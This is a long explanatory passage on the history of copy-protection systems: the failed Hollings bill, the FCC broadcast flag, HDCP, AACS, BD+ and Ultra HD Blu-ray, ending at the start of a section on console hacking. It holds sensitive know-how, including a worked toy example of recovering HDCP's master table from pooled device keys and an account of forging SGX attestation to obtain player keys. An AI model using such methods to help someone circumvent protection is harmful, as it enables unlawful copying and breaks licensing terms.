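1. Device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on security standards.
2. If they succeeded, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have turned their agreement into a regulation. Otherwise the FCC would have written the standards itself, in consultation with the same groups and the Register of Copyrights.
3. Once the regulation took effect, nobody could have sold a non-compliant device, or knowingly removed the protection from a compliant one. The penalties would have been those of section 1201.

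An agreed standard would have taken effect within about 31 months of the bill becoming law. The standard had to resist attack, and any software in it had to be open source. Those two requirements are hard to combine without code signing, because owners could otherwise change the source code to remove the restriction.

The Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade body, supported the bill, and computer companies opposed it. The CCIA (2002), a trade association of computer and communications companies, predicted that the bill would freeze innovation and do nothing to prevent illegal copying. Its president, Ed Black, said manufacturers would need the FCC's written approval before they could improve a product. He overstated this, because the bill did not require approval of individual products and let industry representatives update a broken standard themselves. But a company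 acting alone could not have departed from the standard.

Some press coverage also overstated the bill's effects. Fox News' *Digital Entertainment Facing Possible Government Regulation* (2002) reported that people would no longer be able to play or copy films or music on their home computers. But the bill protected home recording of broadcast, cable and satellite programmes for personal use, and it directed the FCC to take account of fair use.

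Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he could not support the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and never reached a vote. The 2002 index to the Congressional Record lists no entries for it after the day Hollings introduced it.

### The broadcast flag

The FCC tried a narrower mandate the following year. American television stations broadcast their digital signals without encryption, so anyone with a tuner could record a perfect copy and upload it. Viacom, which then owned CBS, threatened to stop the network's high-definition programmes unless the FCC acted, according to Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag*. In November 2003 the FCC adopted the broadcast flag, a short code that a station could insert into its signal to mark a programme that viewers should not redistribute.

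The rule covered devices made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television. These devices would have had to check for the flag and, if they found it, use approved protection when recording the high-definition signal or sending it to another device in digital form. The rule did not restrict analogue outputs.

According to Converge Digest, the FCC said that viewers would still be able to make digital copies. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped lead the legal challenge, described the affected receivers as crippled. The two descriptions are compatible, because people could have made copies but played them only on equipment that supported the approved protection. The EFF also objected that the rule would have stopped companies from making open hardware, which an owner could reprogram to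 ignore the flag.

Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule. The court first asked for more argument on whether any of them had the right to sue, then accepted that at least one library did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005). On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline for manufacturers, the court unanimously struck the rule down.

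In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to require the broadcast flag, without deciding whether the flag was a good idea. Congress had given the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, but the flag affected a television only after the broadcast had arrived and the communication was over. The FCC had never claimed "such sweeping authority" in its seven decades. When it had earlier required television sets to include UHF tuners, it had relied on a specific act of Congress.

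Congress could therefore have restored the broadcast flag. The president of the National Association of Broadcasters promised to seek a new law, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*, but proposals in 2006 did not pass. In August 2011 the FCC deleted the rule along with more than 80 other obsolete media regulations. In the meantime, CBS had continued to broadcast in high definition.

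Broadcasters have since found a way to control copying without a legal mandate. Some stations that use the newer ATSC 3.0 standard encrypt their signals, so a receiver needs licensed keys to show the programme. Manufacturers accept the licence terms because their televisions could not otherwise show those channels.

### Definitions, approval and old equipment

Mandates that covered fewer devices were easier to defend but less useful. The FCC's rule did not cover PCs without digital tuners, so they could still copy any programme that someone else had recorded. Hollings's bill did cover them, which gave the whole computer industry a reason to fight it. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that would require location checks in advanced chips for export, defines the devices it covers narrowly.

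Someone also has to decide which protection technologies are acceptable. For video recorders, Congress named one in the statute, so replacing it required a new act. Hollings relied first on an agreement between the industries, although he complained in the bill itself that competing business interests had prevented one. For the broadcast flag, the FCC judged applications itself, and in August 2004 it approved 13 technologies. One was a TiVo feature for sending recordings to an owner's other devices. Film studios and the National Football League had opposed it, so TiVo had to defend it before a regulator against the companies whose programmes its customers recorded. Ed Black's warning was more accurate about the broadcast flag than about the bill he was attacking.

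All three measures spared old equipment. The DMCA still let people resell used video recorders, Hollings's bill exempted devices that consumers had already bought, and the FCC's rule applied only to newly made receivers. This was fair to owners, but it would have weakened copy control for years. A tuner made before July 2005 could have recorded unprotected programmes for as long as it worked, and its owner could have shared them online.

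### Whether the ban on tools worked

After 2005 the studios had no general copy-control mandate, and the ban on tools was the strongest part of section 1201 they had left. The ban's effect is hard to measure because it applied nationwide from October 1998, a year before a program for decrypting DVDs appeared, so there is no earlier period for comparison. No published study seems to have estimated how many more people would have used such tools if they had been legal.

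Court cases give some indirect evidence that the ban removed commercial copying programs from American shops. 321 Studios sold a popular program for copying DVDs until a federal court ordered it to stop in February 2004, and the company closed that August. In 2009 another court blocked RealNetworks from selling a similar program.

In 2000 a court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take down the DVD decryption program, but the program continued to spread. VideoLAN, a French non-profit that makes a popular media player, still distributes a free library that decrypts DVDs.

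The history of software piracy suggests a similar division. Ross Anderson, in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), another chapter of his textbook, recalls that hobbyists used debugging programs to strip the copy protection from new software and published the results anonymously. Large companies became reluctant to use unlicensed software after the industry sued a few of them. Those were ordinary copyright cases, not section 1201 cases, but they fit the same pattern, in which legal threats worked on organisations that could be found and had money to lose.

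The ban probably made copying DVDs less convenient for people who would have bought a program in a shop. It did little to stop people from downloading films that had already been decrypted. A ban on tools for unlocking computers could have more effect, since owners have to unlock each machine separately.

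## HDCP and the leak of its master key

Intel designed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to protect video on the cable between a player and a screen. After the player decrypts a film, HDCP encrypts the picture again before it travels over the cable, which was originally DVI and is now usually HDMI or DisplayPort. In August 2004, the FCC approved HDCP as one of 13 technologies for the broadcast flag.

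Encryption alone would not be enough, because a recorder could pose as a television and ask for the video. The player therefore demands proof that the receiving device is licensed. The computer scientist Edward Felten explained in *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (Princeton CITP, 2006) that the two devices begin with a handshake, which lets each check that the other is authorised and gives both a secret key for the video.

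Digital Content Protection LLC, an Intel subsidiary, licenses HDCP. The revision history in its specification (Digital Content Protection, 2003) dates the first draft to September 1999 and version 1.0 to February 2000. Manufacturers pay an annual fee and agree not to design a licensed device to copy protected video, or let it pass the video on in high definition to a screen without HDCP.

### How two devices reach the same number

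Intel wanted HDCP to be very cheap. According to *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, HDCP's designers told the academic cryptographers who later broke it that the circuit had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates. One ready-made circuit for RSA, a standard public-key method, needed 18,000 gates by itself, so Intel's designers invented a scheme that uses little more than addition.

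The licensor keeps a secret master key, a table of 56-bit numbers with 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device receives a public vector of 20 ones and 20 zeros. To make the device's private keys, the licensor takes the 20 rows that match the positions of the ones and adds them column by column, keeping only the lowest 56 bits of each sum. This gives the device 40 private keys of 56 bits each.

When someone connects a player to a screen, the devices do the following:

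1. The player sends its public vector and a random number.
2. The screen sends back its own public vector.
3. Each device adds up those of its own private keys that the ones in the other's vector select. Both arrive at the same 56-bit number, which never crosses the cable.
4. The screen scrambles this shared number with the random number into a short check value and sends it. The player does the same calculation and compares.
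5. If the values match, and the screen's vector is not on a list of revoked devices, the player encrypts the video with a key stream that depends on the shared number.

A toy version with three rows and three columns shows why both devices get the same answer. It keeps only the last two digits of every sum, and it drops the rule that half the digits in a public vector must be ones. The secret table is symmetric, which means that the entry in row 1, column 2 equals the entry in row 2, column 1, and so on:

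| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 12 | 47 | 30 |
| Row 2 | 47 | 25 | 68 |
| Row 3 | 30 | 68 | 91 |

Suppose the player's public vector is 110. The licensor adds rows 1 and 2 and gives the player the sums, 59, 72 and 98, as its private keys. The screen's vector is 011, so its keys are the sums of rows 2 and 3, which are 77, 93 and 59 (the last sum is 159, with the hundreds digit dropped).

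The screen's vector selects the player's second and third keys, which add up to 72 + 98 = 170, or 70 modulo 100. The player's vector selects the screen's first and second keys, and 77 + 93 is also 170. Both sums combine the same four entries of the table (47, 30, 25 and 68), though neither device has the table. A device with made-up private keys would almost certainly get a different number and fail the check.

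The real table does not have to be symmetric, because the sums still match if the licensor makes players' keys from its rows and screens' keys from its columns.

### Why the keys of 40 devices reveal the table

The scheme is linear, so adding or subtracting the private keys of two public vectors gives the private keys for the vectors' sum or difference. Anyone who knows both sets of keys can therefore compute the new ones without the licensor's help.

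In the toy version, suppose that an attacker has extracted the keys of the player, the screen and a third device, which has the vector 111 and the keys 89, 40 and 89. Subtracting the screen's vector from the third device's leaves 100, which stands for row 1 alone. Subtracting their keys in the same order gives 12, 47 and 30, which is row 1 of the secret table. The attacker adds 100 to any negative result. Subtracting the player's keys from the third device's gives row 3, and subtracting row 1 from the player's keys gives row 2.

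The attacker now has everything the licensor has. He can invent a device with the vector 101, add rows 1 and 3, and get the keys 42, 15 and 21. If he connects it to the genuine screen, his device computes 15 + 21 = 36. The screen computes 77 + 59 = 136, which is 36 modulo 100, and accepts the device. He can also eavesdrop on any two devices, since he can read both public vectors from the cable and compute the matching private keys.

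The real attack works the same way, with 40 devices instead of three. Crosby and colleagues calculated that the arithmetic would take a few seconds on a desktop computer. The 40 vectors must differ enough that combining them can produce every other vector. In a simulation, a random set of 40 devices met this condition about 30% of the time, and a set of 50 contained a suitable 40 in 99.9% of trials. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker could check whether a set was suitable before opening any of the devices.

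An attacker might take devices apart to get the keys, reverse-engineer software players, or buy the keys. Under the licence agreement, manufacturers could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so, according to the paper, the licensor was in essence selling much of its master secret to every licensee.

A better way of generating the keys would not have helped. Intel's specification did not describe the licensor's method, but Crosby and colleagues proved that any method that let all devices agree on a number this way must be equivalent to a 40 by 40 table, and so open to the same attack. If the licensor had signed every public vector, attackers could not have invented new ones, but they could still have eavesdropped and cloned real devices. Cryptographers already knew of this weakness. Rolf Blom, who had published a very similar scheme in the 1980s, saw at once that users could break it by pooling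 their keys.

### Nine years of warning

Crosby and colleagues presented their analysis at a workshop in November 2001, almost nine years before the master key became public. They recommended that the industry abandon HDCP and use standard cryptography.

Others also found the flaw. Keith Irwin published similar attacks that July. IT World Canada (2001) reported that the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told a hackers' conference in August that an experienced IT person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but that he would not publish his method because he feared prosecution or a lawsuit in the United States under the DMCA. He did not rely on the law's exception for encryption research. In a personal statement accompanying the web version of his paper with colleagues, Scott Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the law stayed as it was.

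None of this seems to have changed the studios' plans. Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) that they were still relying on HDCP for the next generation of discs, as they had five years earlier. In 2005 a European industry association made HDCP a requirement for the "HD ready" label on televisions. By the time anyone used the flaw, a very large number of homes had HDCP chips.

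### The master key becomes public

On 13 September 2010 someone anonymously posted a table of numbers online and said it was the HDCP master key. News sites reported the post the next day, and Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. An Intel spokesman said the company had used the key to make working device keys.

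Nobody has publicly established that the key came from inside the company, although people usually call this a leak. Intel said it was investigating, and later that it thought someone had worked the key out. That was possible. In January 2011 a Stony Brook University team reported that it had reconstructed the master key from the private keys of 41 computer monitors, which it had extracted with ordinary equipment and no visible damage. The team included Rob Johnson, who co-wrote the 2001 paper.

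Publishing the master key broke both parts of the handshake, as Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. An eavesdropper could compute the keys of the devices on the cable and decrypt the video, and a manufacturer without a licence could make keys that any player would accept.

HDCP's designers had prepared for the theft of keys from individual devices. The licensor could put a compromised device's public vector on a signed list that studios distributed on new discs, and players would then not send video to that device. This assumed that a pirate had only the keys he had stolen. With the master key, he could switch to a new vector whenever the licensor blocked the old one. Each vector has 20 ones among 40 binary digits, so there are about 138 billion possible vectors, and blocking them all would have blocked every genuine television too. The licensor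 could not replace the master key either, because devices with keys from the new one would not have worked with those already sold.

Intel's public position was that little would change. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that a spokesman said the company did not think anyone could use the key in software alone, and would take legal action if an unauthorised HDCP device appeared on the market. TechSpot quoted Intel as counting on several hundred licensees to keep using the system, and on DMCA remedies against anyone else.

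Intel's claim about software was disproved within two weeks. On 30 September, Mason (2010) reported in *Software HDCP workaround released* that Johnson and his colleague Mikhail Rubnich had written a program that decrypted full high-definition video in real time on a mainstream PC. Intel was still partly right, since recording from the cable also requires hardware to capture the signal.

The hardware needed to use the leaked key turned out to be cheap. Intel had argued that an HDCP chip based on the master key would be highly complex and expensive to produce, which prompted two researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany to try another way, according to innovations-report's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP*. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) describes their device, a board with ordinary HDMI sockets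 and a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. Placed between a Blu-ray player and a television, the board decrypted the video and sent it to an unprotected screen without either device detecting it. Güneysu put the cost of materials at €200, and the board sold for $349, or $199 to universities, Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* reported.

Few pirates needed such a board. They could already decrypt Blu-ray discs directly, which gave them a smaller file of the original quality with the menus intact. HDCP's collapse is therefore weak evidence of how much piracy it had prevented, because the people most determined to copy films were not capturing them from the cable.

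### HDCP 2 and the boxes that remove it

Digital Content Protection had published a replacement, version 2.0, in October 2008, before the leak. The *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* describes a design that shares almost nothing with the old one. Each screen has its own RSA key pair and a certificate signed by the licensor. The player checks the certificate, chooses a random secret and encrypts it so that only that screen can read it. If the licensor's signing key leaked, pirates could certify their own devices but could not compute other devices' private keys.

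HDCP 2 also checks that the screen is nearby by requiring it to answer a challenge within 7 milliseconds, so that nobody can relay a film to a television in another country.

The cryptographer Matthew Green found serious mistakes in HDCP 2.1, which he described in Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012). Players did not have to prove their identity, and screens protected a stored secret with a form of encryption that undoes itself when applied twice. An attacker posing as a player could therefore get a screen to reveal the secret from an earlier session. Martin Kaiser confirmed this on a Samsung television and phone. Separately, an attacker could alter the messages in which devices agreed on which form of the distance test to use. The licensor corrected both problems that year in version 2.2, after Green had privately warned the affected companies.

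The repair did not apply to devices already in people's homes. Films can carry a flag that forbids players to send them to screens with an HDCP version older than 2.2, and studios were expected to set it for 4K video. Some early 4K televisions lacked version 2.2, so even owners who had copied nothing could not watch protected 4K films on them.

Small companies sell boxes that get round HDCP's restrictions. A buyer may want one to connect an old projector or several screens, but a pirate can use the same box to record. In August 2015 a 4K episode of *Breaking Bad* appeared online with a label suggesting that someone had captured it from an HDMI cable, which led to rumours that HDCP 2.2 was broken. That November the Chinese company LegendSky released a box that converted a 2.2 signal to a less protected one.

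Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection sued LegendSky on 31 December 2015. LegendSky replied that its box did not strip the protection and only converted it to an older version, which it said the DMCA allowed. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone with the published master key can decrypt the older version, HDCP 1. The parties settled in May 2016, so no court ruled on LegendSky's argument.

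### Why manufacturers still use it

Before the leak, Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *HDCP* that the encryption existed "only as a hook on which to hang lawsuits", a purpose that did not depend on secrecy. Few people could capture raw high-definition video at the time, and he expected the master key to be public by the time more people could. But as long as a signal is encrypted, however weakly, a company that sells an unlicensed screen or converter risks being sued for selling a circumvention tool.

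Felten called HDCP "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market" more than a security system. He predicted in September 2010 that the large electronics companies would go on taking licences, and they did, although they could now have made working keys without paying. Each had a reputation and retail sales to protect, and a reason to stay on good terms with the film studios. The case that followed also fits his account.

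The law against circumvention has limits. In December 2011, at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, the American hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described a device that used the master key to lay text or pictures over a protected film. The device replaced encrypted pixels with others encrypted the same way and never decrypted the film. Huang argued that this was not circumvention, and that the master key therefore had a lawful commercial use.

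Almost every new television and games console still supports HDCP, and the licensor issued version 2.3 for HDMI in February 2018. Streaming services such as Netflix send 4K films only to equipment that supports version 2.2 or later. Most owners now notice HDCP only when a handshake fails and the screen stays black. It also keeps recorders that accept protected video out of ordinary shops, although a determined buyer can find a converter online.

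## Blu-ray keys, revocation and the retreat from the PC

HDCP protects a film only on its way to the screen. The disc is encrypted separately, and the film industry's first system for this was the Content Scramble System (CSS), which arrived with the DVD in 1996.

In *Copyright and DRM*, Anderson recalls that engineers designed CSS in a rush because the studios would not release major films on DVD without it. They limited its keys to 40 bits to comply with American export rules, but the cipher was so weak that the effective key length was only 16 bits, or about 65,000 possible keys.

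Each DVD carries about 400 copies of the key to its contents, each encrypted under a different player key. If a player key leaked, the licensor could in theory have left the copy encrypted under it off new discs. But every player that used that key would then have been unable to play new films, and the cipher was so weak that anyone with one player key could calculate others.

The licensor also required makers of player software to disguise their code, which open-source programmers could not do, so Linux users had no lawful player. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. They had found a player key that one software company had hidden badly. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and the courts acquitted him in 2003.

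### A tree of keys

The studios wanted the next system to survive a leaked key. Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic and Toshiba developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) and released its specification in April 2005. Both rival high-definition disc formats, Blu-ray and HD DVD, adopted it. AACS uses a public, well-tested cipher with 128-bit keys, and all the known breaks have bypassed the cipher.

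Its main novelty is the media key block, a file on every disc that lets licensed players compute a shared secret and shuts out any that the licensor has revoked. Under the specification from the licensing body, AACS LA (2019), a player opens a film in four steps:

1. It finds the entry in the media key block that applies to it, and uses one of its stored device keys to compute the processing key for that entry.
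2. It uses the processing key to decrypt the media key.
3. It combines the media key with the volume identifier, a number that the factory writes on the disc in a way that home recorders cannot copy. On a PC, the disc drive gives this number only to a program with a valid certificate.
4. The result decrypts the title key, and the title key decrypts the film.

Pay-television companies had used a simpler scheme of this kind. Anderson writes that an operator could change the keys of ten million subscribers and leave out a pirate with fewer than fifty messages. But each subscriber's card had to receive those messages. A Blu-ray player may never go online, so every disc has to carry whatever the player needs.

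Suppose there are only eight players, numbered 1 to 8. Players 1 and 2 form a pair, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The first two pairs form one group of four and the last two form another. Every player, pair and group of four has a key. Anyone who knows a group's key can compute the keys of all its members, but nobody can work back from a member's key to the group's.

The licensor gives each player the keys of the branches it does not belong to. Player 3 gets the key of player 4, the key of the pair 1–2 and the key of the group 5–8. From these it can compute every player's individual key except its own.

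To exclude player 3, the licensor encrypts the media key on new discs with the key assigned to player 3, which every player except player 3 can obtain. Player 4 already has it, players 1 and 2 can compute it from the key for the pair 3–4, and players 5 to 8 can compute it from the key for the group 1–4. Player 3 can therefore still play old discs but not new ones.

Excluding players 3 and 6 together is harder, because each knows the other's key. AACS therefore gives every smaller group its own set of keys. The licensor writes one entry that only players 1, 2 and 4 can open, using the set for the first group of four, and another that only players 5, 7 and 8 can open. Players 3 and 6 can't open either entry even if they pool their keys, whereas pooled keys had broken HDCP.

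In this small tree each player stores six keys: three for the whole tree, two for its group of four and one for its pair. A real player stores 253, enough for a tree of about 4.2 million players. Each revocation adds 1.28 entries to the block on average, according to AACS LA, so a thousand scattered revocations take up about 20 kilobytes of encrypted keys.

AACS LA allowed several devices to share one set of keys, so revoking one copy of a program could cut off every other copy.

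### From title keys to the processing key

In late December 2006 someone calling himself muslix64 released a program that decrypted HD DVDs if the user supplied the title key. People soon learned to read title keys from the memory of a running player. Felten wrote in CITP Blog's *AACS Decryption Code Released* that the program was no big deal by itself but was "the first step in the meltdown of AACS".

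Copying films with title keys was slow, because someone had to get hold of each disc, extract its key and publish it. Even so, by mid-January 2007 a website had a shared database of title keys, and decrypted films were on file-sharing networks.

On 11 February a member of the Doom9 forum known as Arnezami extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player program. Halderman (2007), in *AACS*, part of a series he and Felten wrote for Princeton's CITP Blog, explained why this was worse than extracting a title key, which opens only one film. Arnezami's key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market.

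This happened because every entry in the media key block has to exclude someone, even when AACS had nobody to exclude. The licensor therefore reserved a place in the tree for a player that did not exist. In the eight-player example, the licensor would never make player 8 and would encrypt the media key under player 8's key. Players 1 to 7 would all compute the same processing key, and publishing it would let anyone decrypt the disc. The real system had 512 separate trees, each with a reserved place, but only one of them appeared to be in use, according to Financial Cryptography (2007).

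A processing key that millions of players can compute also doesn't reveal which player it was taken from. Financial Cryptography pointed out that if someone had taken one from a hardware player, AACS LA would seemingly have had no way to work out how to respond.

### The attempt to suppress a number

In April 2007 AACS LA and the Motion Picture Association of America began writing to websites, citing the DMCA and demanding that they remove the key, a 16-byte number short enough to fit on a T-shirt. On 1 May the news site Digg deleted stories that contained it. Users reposted the number until it filled the front page, and that night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, stopped the deletions. A Google search for the number found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

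Felten put up a web page that gave each visitor a random 128-bit number to own, reasoning that if AACS LA could own one, so could anyone else.

There was little left to protect by the time the letters were sent, because the key had been public for two months and AACS LA had announced on 16 April that it had revoked the device keys of PowerDVD and WinDVD, two popular software players. Their users had to install an update to play later films. The published key will always open discs sold before then.

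### How long each revocation lasted

Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) noted that both disc formats were designed with such breaks in mind, and that the interesting question was how well they would recover. The first discs with a new media key block, the *Matrix* trilogy, went on sale on 22 May, 100 days after Arnezami's discovery. SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, could decrypt them by 17 May. On 23 May someone posted the new processing key in a comment on Felten's page about owning numbers.

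AACS LA issued further versions of the block, and the dates are known for some of them:

| Version of the block | First discs | Break | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 11 February 2007 | 299 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None (5 days before release) |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 198 days |
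| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

These dates come mostly from forum posts. Those for versions 3, 7 and 8 show when SlySoft's program could copy the discs, while those for versions 9 and 12 show when hobbyists succeeded, and SlySoft may well have been faster. The two long delays are therefore weak evidence that AACS was getting stronger.

Halderman had expected a processing key from a later disc to open only that disc or a few others, but the key posted in May 2007 opened version 3 discs generally.

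The licensor, AACS LA, can revoke only the keys it knows have leaked, so attackers kept quiet about theirs. CITP Blog's *AACS* (2007) had pointed out this limit a month before Arnezami's discovery. SlySoft took keys from several players, and the same blog, then called Freedom to Tinker, explained that an attacker could hold some back until AACS LA had revoked all the known ones, then use the rest one at a time.

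AACS did include a feature, traitor tracing, for identifying a quiet leaker. Studios put several versions of some scenes on a disc, each under a different key, and any one player can decrypt only one version of each scene. The versions in a pirated copy then show which group of players it came from. But discs were not yet using the feature in February 2007, according to CITP Blog. AACS LA later introduced a new kind of media key block, which it said had better long-term forensic capabilities.

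### BD+, a program on each disc

Some studios, notably Fox, added a further layer to their Blu-ray discs called BD+, which the American company Cryptography Research designed. Every Blu-ray player contains a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a small program stored on the disc. The program can check the player for signs of tampering. The studio can also damage parts of the video before pressing the disc, and the player needs the program's output to repair them, so someone who defeats only AACS gets a film with spoiled scenes.

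AACS could only withdraw keys. The BD+ program comes with the disc, so a studio can change the protection itself by writing a new program for its next film, without changing anybody's player.

In July 2007 an industry analyst, Richard Doherty, predicted that BD+ would probably hold for ten years. The first BD+ films went on sale that October, and about five months later, in March 2008, SlySoft announced that its software could copy BD+ discs. New BD+ code on discs released late in 2008 stopped SlySoft again for some weeks.

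SlySoft only had to imitate a licensed player well enough to return the answers the disc's program checked for. Delaying copying by a few months still has some value, since a new film sells best in its first weeks. But once SlySoft had a working imitation, it could open all the earlier BD+ discs too, and each new version of the code had to stop a company that already knew how the BD+ virtual machine worked.

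### Ultra HD discs and Intel's enclave

For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc that launched in 2015, AACS LA produced a second version of the system and did not publish its specification. On PCs, player software now had to run inside an enclave, an area of memory protected by Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel processors. Neither Windows nor the PC's owner is supposed to be able to read what is inside. Palladium's agents would have had similar protection. In *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, Batori said SGX was a major reason that almost nothing about how the new system worked had become public.

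The requirements excluded most PCs. Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, lists SGX, support in the motherboard's firmware and HDCP 2.2. CCC's *Full AACSess*, the programme entry for Batori's talk, adds Windows 10 and an Intel chip from the seventh to the tenth generation. The free-software GNU Project objects in *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom* that playback also required a disc drive certified by AACS LA and a processor with built-in graphics. AMD's processors never had SGX, so their owners could not play the discs officially. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only licensed program.

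PowerDVD received the new keys from CyberLink's server only after its enclave had proved, by remote attestation, that it was genuine CyberLink code in a genuine Intel enclave. The enclave then stored the keys in encrypted form. This removed the weakness of 2007, because the keys never appeared in ordinary memory.

In 2022 van Schaik, Seto, Batori and other university researchers got the keys anyway. *SoK* describes how they used an Intel chip that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a flaw disclosed in August 2018 that leaks the contents of enclaves, to extract the chip's attestation key. They could then run CyberLink's code as an ordinary program, where they could watch it, and sign a false statement that it was running in an enclave. The server accepted the statement and sent them working keys, which they used to play an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

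Intel's attestation service reported such chips as out of date, but CyberLink accepted them anyway, because rejecting them would have meant turning away paying customers who had done nothing wrong. The fix that restores a chip's trusted status comes in a firmware update from the PC's manufacturer, and many owners never update their firmware. Van Schaik and colleagues examined updates from six manufacturers and found that the typical wait after a flaw became public was 52 days, ranging from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo. Windows could deliver some of the fixes sooner, but it loads them too late in start-up to restore the trusted status. On their website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*), the researchers expected CyberLink to go on accepting unpatched machines.

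The attack is more a lesson about attestation than about piracy, because copies of Ultra HD films were already circulating by 2017, and that year someone posted the keys to dozens of them. The researchers thought AACS 2 itself was well designed and blamed the failure on its reliance on SGX. They advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different keys and to use traitor tracing, so that AACS LA could revoke one group without cutting off everyone.

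### PCs without a licensed player

Intel had by then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation, but kept it in server chips. Intel confirms on a support page, last reviewed in April 2022, that systems with the newer chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray. Tom's Hardware reported the same of the twelfth generation in *Alder Lake Systems Can't Play UHD Blu-rays*. A customer who replaced an old PC with a faster one could therefore no longer play discs she had bought.

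CyberLink eventually decided that supporting the discs on newer processors and versions of Windows was not feasible. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so in 2026 official playback on a PC depends on ageing Intel hardware and an ageing operating system. Standalone players and games consoles with disc drives still play the films. The licensors could have relaxed the rules for PCs, but they kept them and lost official playback on newer machines.

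People were still routinely copying new discs without SGX in 2025, including Ultra HD ones, and probably still are. Copying programs generally rely on keys that a few people extract and either share or keep private, and on drives that do not enforce the certificate check. AACS LA has had more success against companies. SlySoft closed in February 2016 under legal pressure, although its developers soon resumed under another name.

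AACS LA seems to have used revocation sparingly. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the media key blocks on published discs and found that AACS LA had revoked nine ranges, covering 45 players, between version 61 and version 70, which dates from about July 2019. By version 72, about three months later, it had added one range of 1,000 players. The full set of trees has room for about two billion.

Revocation kept AACS in use after leaks that would have defeated CSS. A leaked key opened only the discs made before AACS LA replaced the media key block, so attackers had to find another key for later discs. After 2007, however, the known delays in finding one never exceeded about six months. The burden fell on people with licensed players, who had to install updates to keep watching new films. Someone who buys an Ultra HD disc today has no licensed program for watching it on a new PC, only unauthorised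 ones.

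## Game consoles that were broken: Xbox, Xbox 360, PlayStation 3 and Switch

A games console is an ordinary computer that runs only the programs its maker has approved. Microsoft had less than two years to develop the first Xbox, so it used PC parts: an Intel processor, 64 MB of memory, a 10 GB hard disk and a cut-down version of Windows 2000. It sold the machine at a loss and expected to earn the money back on games. *17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) points out that a customer who bought an Xbox to run Linux therefore cost Microsoft money. Microsoft also wanted to keep out copied games, games from publishers who paid it no royalty, and rival browsers and media players. Its single defence against all of these was to make the Xbox run only software that Microsoft had signed.

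Console makers have advantages that PC makers lack. They design the hardware and the system software, run the online service, and can change any of them in the next production run. Their customers mostly accept the restriction because they want the games.

Early consoles did not check the program itself. According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, the Atari 2600 of 1977 ran any cartridge that fitted. From 1985 Nintendo put matching chips in its console and cartridges, and the console kept restarting if it did not find the right chip. An Atari subsidiary got around this by copying the chip. Sony's first PlayStation checked the disc for a mark that home disc writers could not reproduce. Within a year there were dozens of designs for modchips, small chips that owners soldered into the console to supply the expected signal.

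The four consoles below did check the code. Each date is for the first public break that let owners run their own code from start-up on every console of that type then on sale.

| Console | Launch | Public break | Time | What failed | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Secret start-up code crossed an unencrypted connection | New chips, which hackers also broke |
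| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | 5 years 9 months | A disturbed processor got a comparison wrong | Only in later hardware |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years 1 month | Signatures reused a number meant to be random | Partly, with new software and hardware |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Flaw in the boot ROM | Only in consoles made later |

Hackers had partial control of some of these machines earlier. In the talk *Console Hacking 2010*, the hacking group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) compared a dozen locked devices. By its count, the first hack took four months for the Xbox and twelve for the Xbox 360.

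### The Xbox and its secret key

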